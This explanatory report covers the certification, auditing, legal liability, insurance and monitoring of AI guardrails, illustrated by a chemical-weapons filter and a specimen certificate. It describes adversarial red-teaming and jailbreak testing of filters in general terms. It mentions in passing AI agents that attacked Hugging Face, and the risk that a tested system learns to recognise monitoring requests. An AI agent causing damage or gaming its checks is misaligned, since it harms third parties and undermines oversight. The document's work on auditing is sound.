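Commercial auditors issue certificates, notably for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard covers an organisation's *management system*, the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which it runs its AI work. National accreditation bodies check the auditors. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between full audits.

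An ISO auditor might ask who is responsible for the filter, how often that person tests it, and what the company did after the last bad result. The standard sets no maximum miss rate, and the auditor doesn't have to test the filter with forbidden requests. A company could in principle hold a valid certificate with a filter that misses 30% of forbidden requests, if it had measured the problem and followed its own procedure for dealing with it.

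AIUC-1, a private certification scheme for AI agents, includes performance tests. It comes from AIUC, a startup that ties certification to insurance. *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, from the British standards body BSI, explains that the scheme combines adversarial testing with an audit of the organisation's policies and controls. BSI conducts the audit. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says the scheme's assessment includes safeguards against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

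ElevenLabs, a certified voice-AI developer, reports that its agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, or about 417 per category if spread evenly. That is a lot of testing, but the total doesn't show how often the agents failed. If an agent passed all 417 tests in a category, and the tests were independent, its failure rate on that kind of test would be below about 0.7%. If it failed ten, the upper limit would be about 4%. A buyer needs to know how many tests the agents failed in each category and whether the testers adapted their attacks.

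AIUC-1 tests the agent as a whole, so a good result may come more from the model's refusals than from the filter. For the company in the example, the ISO certificate would be evidence that somebody looks after the filter, and AIUC-1 would be evidence about the product that contains the filter. The company would still have to commission its own test of the 1% and 0.5% limits.

### What the law requires in December 2026

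Most of the laws below apply to companies that make the most powerful models, not to companies that buy a filter. The table lists duties to let outsiders test safeguards separately from duties to publish information.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires of outsiders or developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Law, with duties arriving in stages | Self-assessment for most uses; an outside body for some |
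| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | In use, voluntary | External evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions |
| California's frontier AI law (TFAIA) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Disclosure only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Disclosure only |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Signed 6 July 2026; audits from 1 January 2028 | Yearly outside audit of compliance |
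| California SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; state criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Nothing compulsory for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Signed 9 September 2026; auditor registry due by 1 January 2029 | Auditors must register; developers need no audit |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | Government evaluators would test models |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verifiers would test; release would need approval |
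| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Independent verifiers, but no binding federal safety standards |

The EU's AI Act requires a *conformity assessment*, a check against the law's requirements, before a high-risk system goes on the market. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and policing. For most of them, the provider assesses its own system. An outside "notified body" is needed mainly for some biometric systems and for products, such as many medical devices, that already needed outside assessment. The Act originally scheduled most of these duties to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most uses. The timing makes little difference to the company in the example, because a general chat assistant isn't normally a high-risk system.

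The developer of the model behind the assistant may have more legal duties. Since August 2025, EU law has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with adversarial attacks, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice of July 2025. Signatories agree to test whether their safeguards can be circumvented and to bring in independent evaluators. They don't need independent evaluators if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched properly and found nobody qualified. The developer uses the evaluators' work in its own risk report, and nobody issues a certificate.

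As written, Illinois's law is the strongest in the United States. DLA Piper (2026) describes it as the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue whose models took more than 10^26 calculations to train. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted documents, though it can forbid copying or make the auditor read them on site.

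But the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which mostly means publishing a safety framework and following it. The bill, as engrossed by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess its safeguards. If a framework promises 1,000 hours of outside red-teaming before each launch, the auditor can check whether that happened, but a vague promise leaves almost nothing to check. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any developer subject to the audit rule.

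California and New York require similar frameworks but no audit. Two newer California laws deal with the auditors instead. The first, as published in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", including rules on competence and conflicts of interest, but states that no developer or deployer has to hire one. The second bars anyone from selling a "covered AI audit" without registering from January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A private test of the chemical-weapons filter would probably fall outside this law, because a covered audit is a check of controls needed to comply with state law.

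OpenAI supported both California laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would get its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. The worry about duplication is reasonable, but SB 813 directs the agency to align its criteria with existing standards and accept equivalent audits where practicable.

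All three proposals in Congress would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. The original version, introduced in July, aimed to set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

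The only American deadline before 2028 for hiring auditors comes from the White House accord with six AI companies, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes is nonbinding. No law in force in the United States requires an outsider to measure a guardrail's error rates. One reason to be cautious about adding such a requirement is that the methods are immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

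### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City already requires outside audits, though of hiring tools rather than guardrails. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers automated tools that screen people for jobs or promotions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers using these tools must get an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, or face civil penalties.

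The audit consists mostly of calculating the share of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then dividing each share by that of the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the *impact ratio* for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

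For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, and they found audit reports from only 18. The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 were breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does that. An employer that decides its recruiters make the real choices doesn't need an audit and doesn't have to explain that decision.

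The city also did little to find violators. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the city had found one. The city had particular trouble when an employer hadn't disclosed that it used AI or hadn't posted an audit. Its complaint system was also poor, but a better one would have had a limited effect, because applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know about. The city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's 13 recommendations.

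A guardrail law could fail in the same ways. Users can't see a filter any more than applicants can see a screening tool, so a regulator that waits for complaints will hear mainly from people whose harmless requests were blocked. Illinois avoids one of the city's mistakes by using computing power and revenue to decide whom its law covers, since these are much easier to check than how far a recruiter relies on a score. But it doesn't set a pass mark for safeguards either. A developer there could get a clean audit with a filter that misses a third of forbidden requests, as long as its framework hadn't promised better.

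### Who is liable when a certified guardrail fails?

If the certified filter lets a production route through, somebody uses it, and people die, the certificate may still have been correct, since a filter can miss some requests and stay within its 1% limit. But the company would face the awkward question of why it launched the system knowing that some answers like this could get out.

In the United States, a court would usually ask whether the company took reasonable care. A certificate can help show that it did. Under SB 813, an audit done to the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Victims could still argue that a careful company would have used a second filter, or that 1% was too high a limit for this danger.

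The vendor's contract will probably cap its liability to the company, perhaps at a year's fees. That cap doesn't bind the victims, who never signed the contract, and in the EU they may soon find it easier to sue the vendor directly. New product-liability rules, which member states have to apply from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and don't require a person injured by a defective product to prove that the maker was careless. Courts will have to decide whether a filter that meets its published miss rate counts as defective.

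An outside firm works under contract to the company it certifies, and people who aren't party to that contract may find it difficult to sue the firm. In the best-known precedent, the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while it held a European certificate. The German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had inspected PIP's quality system on announced visits but had not tested the implants. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that such certifiers have no general duty to test products or make surprise visits, though they must act on signs of trouble. French courts later found TÜV Rheinland negligent. A firm that certifies only a company's procedures is in a similar position if buyers think it tested the guardrail itself, so it has good reason to state plainly what it didn't test.

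The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. That seems aimed at agents that do damage themselves, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The act would be harder to apply to a case where a poisoner uses a chatbot's answer.

### Should a certificate shield the deployer?

Some lawmakers want certificates to give developers more protection in court. An early version of California's SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have created a *rebuttable presumption*, meaning that courts would have assumed the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care until the injured person proved otherwise. California dropped the idea, but an Ohio bill contains a similar presumption for verified models, according to an analysis by the Ohio Legislature.

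Supporters of a legal shield can point out that companies need a reason to join a voluntary scheme. An audit costs money and may reveal embarrassing faults, so a company that gets no legal benefit may decide it is better off not knowing about them. A presumption of reasonable care would reward companies that get audited. It would also tell developers in advance what care the law expects of them, and a victim with good evidence of carelessness could still win in court.

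Victims rarely have that evidence. The logs, settings and version history of the filter belong to the company or the vendor, and without them nobody can show that the threshold was wrong at the time of the harm. Developers would also have more reason to look for a lenient verifier, since the certificate would be worth money in court. A legal shield also weakens the incentive to exceed the standard, which matters for guardrails because attackers keep improving after the standard is written.

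A Minnesota bill would usefully narrow this legal protection. According to the bill tracker track.mn, the presumption would apply only if a licensed organisation had verified the system at the time of the injury, and only if the injury came from a risk and a part of the market that the organisation was licensed to verify. For example, a certificate for a chemical-weapons filter would be no defence if the assistant had helped somebody build a bomb.

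Even so, the rule California enacted suits guardrails better. A test like the one in the example can establish an error rate on a stated set of requests and the results of a limited attack. A court can weigh both, but neither is strong enough evidence to justify making the victim disprove that the company took care. If a legislature does adopt a shield, it could at least protect only companies that keep their logs and hand them over.

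### What insurance adds

An insurer that certifies a system too leniently loses money, while an ordinary auditor may not. AIUC's founder, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that independent bodies, not Toyota, carry out car crash tests, and the company expects AI to follow the same path. Fortune also cites UL, an electrical goods testing laboratory that grew out of the insurance industry. Insurers can charge more to cover a system with a weak filter, and they see claims from many customers, so they may learn about a fault before any one customer does.

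Insurance works best for frequent, moderate losses, such as an agent giving customers wrong refunds, because insurers can estimate their cost from past claims. A chemical attack is a poor fit because there are hardly any past claims and the damage could far exceed the policy's limit. The insurer pays only up to that limit, so it has little financial reason to care whether an attack would kill ten people or a thousand. If 200 of its customers rent the same filter, one new jailbreak can also defeat the filter at all 200 companies on the same afternoon.

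AIUC also has an interest in certifying companies because it wants to sell them insurance. This interest is less worrying than an auditor's wish to keep a client, as long as the insurer keeps much of the risk. A buyer should ask how much the policy pays, which harms it excludes, and whether it covers injured third parties or only the policyholder's losses.

### Which changes should end a certificate?

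Under the EU AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to four or five years, depending on the type of system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, and Illinois and New York City chose yearly audits. These periods suit things that change slowly, but a vendor can change a cloud filter overnight.

Website security, by contrast, has moved toward shorter-lived certificates. Until March 2026, the certificates that let a browser confirm it has reached the right website could last up to 398 days. The industry then cut the maximum to 200 days, and it plans to reach 47 days by 2029. One reason is that browsers don't reliably learn when an issuer has cancelled a certificate, so an early expiry date limits how long they can keep accepting it. A guardrail certificate needs an early expiry date for the same reason, along with a list of events that end it sooner.

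| Change | Result that lapses | What the firm has to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New filter version, threshold or setting | Miss rate, false-positive rate and attack result | All three tests |
| New model behind the filter | Attack result, and error rates on the model's answers | The attack test, and a sample of new answers |
| New wording or a new chemical in the policy | Miss rate and false-positive rate for the part that changed | Newly labelled cases on that part |
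| New tools, such as web search or file uploads | Attack result | Attacks through the new route |
| New language or type of customer | Both error rates | Fresh samples from the new users |
| Newly published attack that works | Attack result | The attack test, after a repair |

Ending a certificate at every change would discourage vendors from fixing jailbreaks, because each fix would leave their customers uncertified until a retest. The certificate could instead stay valid for, say, 14 days after an emergency repair while the firm retests. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning don't trigger a new assessment if the provider planned and documented them at the first one. An outside firm could agree in advance that the vendor may add blocked phrases without a full retest, but may not raise the threshold.

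New attacks are the hardest trigger to define, because somebody publishes a jailbreak almost every week and most of them won't work on this filter. The firm could try each widely reported jailbreak within seven days, using the ten set questions from the attack test. If it got a full answer to even one question, it would suspend the attack result. The two error rates would remain valid, since they describe requests that nobody had adapted to get past the filter.

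### Yearly review and continuous monitoring

If a filter gets worse on a random day, a yearly review will detect the decline six months later on average. Continuous monitoring can detect at least some kinds of failure within a week.

The firm could send the filter the same 300 forbidden requests every week, mixed in with ordinary traffic. Suppose the filter's true miss rate is 0.5% and the firm raises an alarm at five or more misses. If the firm instead used fresh requests each week, it would get a false alarm in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If an update raised the miss rate to 3%, the firm would have about a 95% chance of catching the change in the first week.

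If the firm reruns the same 300 requests and a traditional classifier's scores move at all, somebody has probably changed the filter, even if every verdict is still right. The firm should replace some of the requests every month, in case the vendor learns to recognise them.

It can also track the share of real traffic that the filter flags, which is close to the false-positive rate, and check whether the running version matches the certified one. If the deployer provides attestations, a program can check the version for every reply.

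Monitoring quickly repeats old tests, so it wouldn't reveal an attack that nobody has thought of or a chemical that the policy left out. People still have to add new tests. At a yearly review, the firm should ask chemists whether the list of agents is still right, interview staff about unfiltered routes, and hire attackers who haven't seen the system before. The firm also needs the power to suspend the certificate on a public page without the company's consent. Otherwise, the company could keep showing customers the certificate after monitoring had revealed a fault.

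### A certificate for the chemical-weapons filter

The specimen below fits on a page. The company, the version numbers and the results are invented, and the limits come from the specification.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Subject** | Chemical-weapons filter, build 7.1.3, checking inputs and outputs on Example Ltd's public chat assistant, model version 4.2 |
| **Finding** | The filter met both of its error limits, and the assistant met its attack limit, in tests that ended on 27 November 2026. This is not a finding that the assistant is safe. |
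| **Policy** | Version 2.0, which forbids production routes and dispersal methods for the agents on its attached list. Three outside chemists reviewed the list. |
| **Forbidden requests** | 2,000 requests in English, written by people outside the vendor and labelled by two chemists. The filter missed 9. Miss rate: below 0.8% (limit 1%). |
| **Permitted requests** | 6,000 requests sampled from real traffic, September to November 2026, with the filter running. The filter blocked 18. False-positive rate: below 0.45% (limit 0.5%). |
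| **Attackers** | 59 people, each with a chemistry degree, an ordinary account, the published jailbreak methods and 40 hours. None got a full answer to any of ten set questions. Success rate for attackers like these: below 5% (limit 5%). |
| **Confidence** | 95% for each bound separately |
| **Taken on trust** | The vendor's statement that build 7.1.3 handled every request. The firm checked Example Ltd's own settings and logs itself. |
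| **Not covered** | Other weapons; other languages; the separate service for software developers; attackers with more time, more skill or a copy of the filter; questions split between several accounts; copies of the model outside the service; whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| **Expiry** | 27 February 2027, or earlier if the filter, model, policy or tools change, if the service opens to a new group of users, or if a new attack gets a full answer to a set question. Emergency repairs: 14 days to retest. |
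| **Payment** | Example Ltd paid a fixed fee, agreed before testing. |
| **Current status** | On the firm's public page, which Example Ltd cannot edit |

Each of the three methods gives a bound that is too low at most 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one bound is too low could be as high as 15%. A firm that wanted 95% confidence in all three could set each bound at about 98.3% confidence, which would take more cases and more attackers.

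The entry on trust may matter most to a careful reader, because the error rates apply only to build 7.1.3. An attestation from the vendor's servers could replace the vendor's word with evidence, but the firm would then have to say who controlled the hardware.

Example Ltd will want to shorten this for its website. "Independent testers found that our filter missed fewer than 1% of forbidden chemical-weapons requests in English" is accurate while the certificate lasts, though it doesn't mention attackers. "Certified safe" would be inaccurate, and the contract should let the testing firm say so publicly if Example Ltd publishes that phrase.
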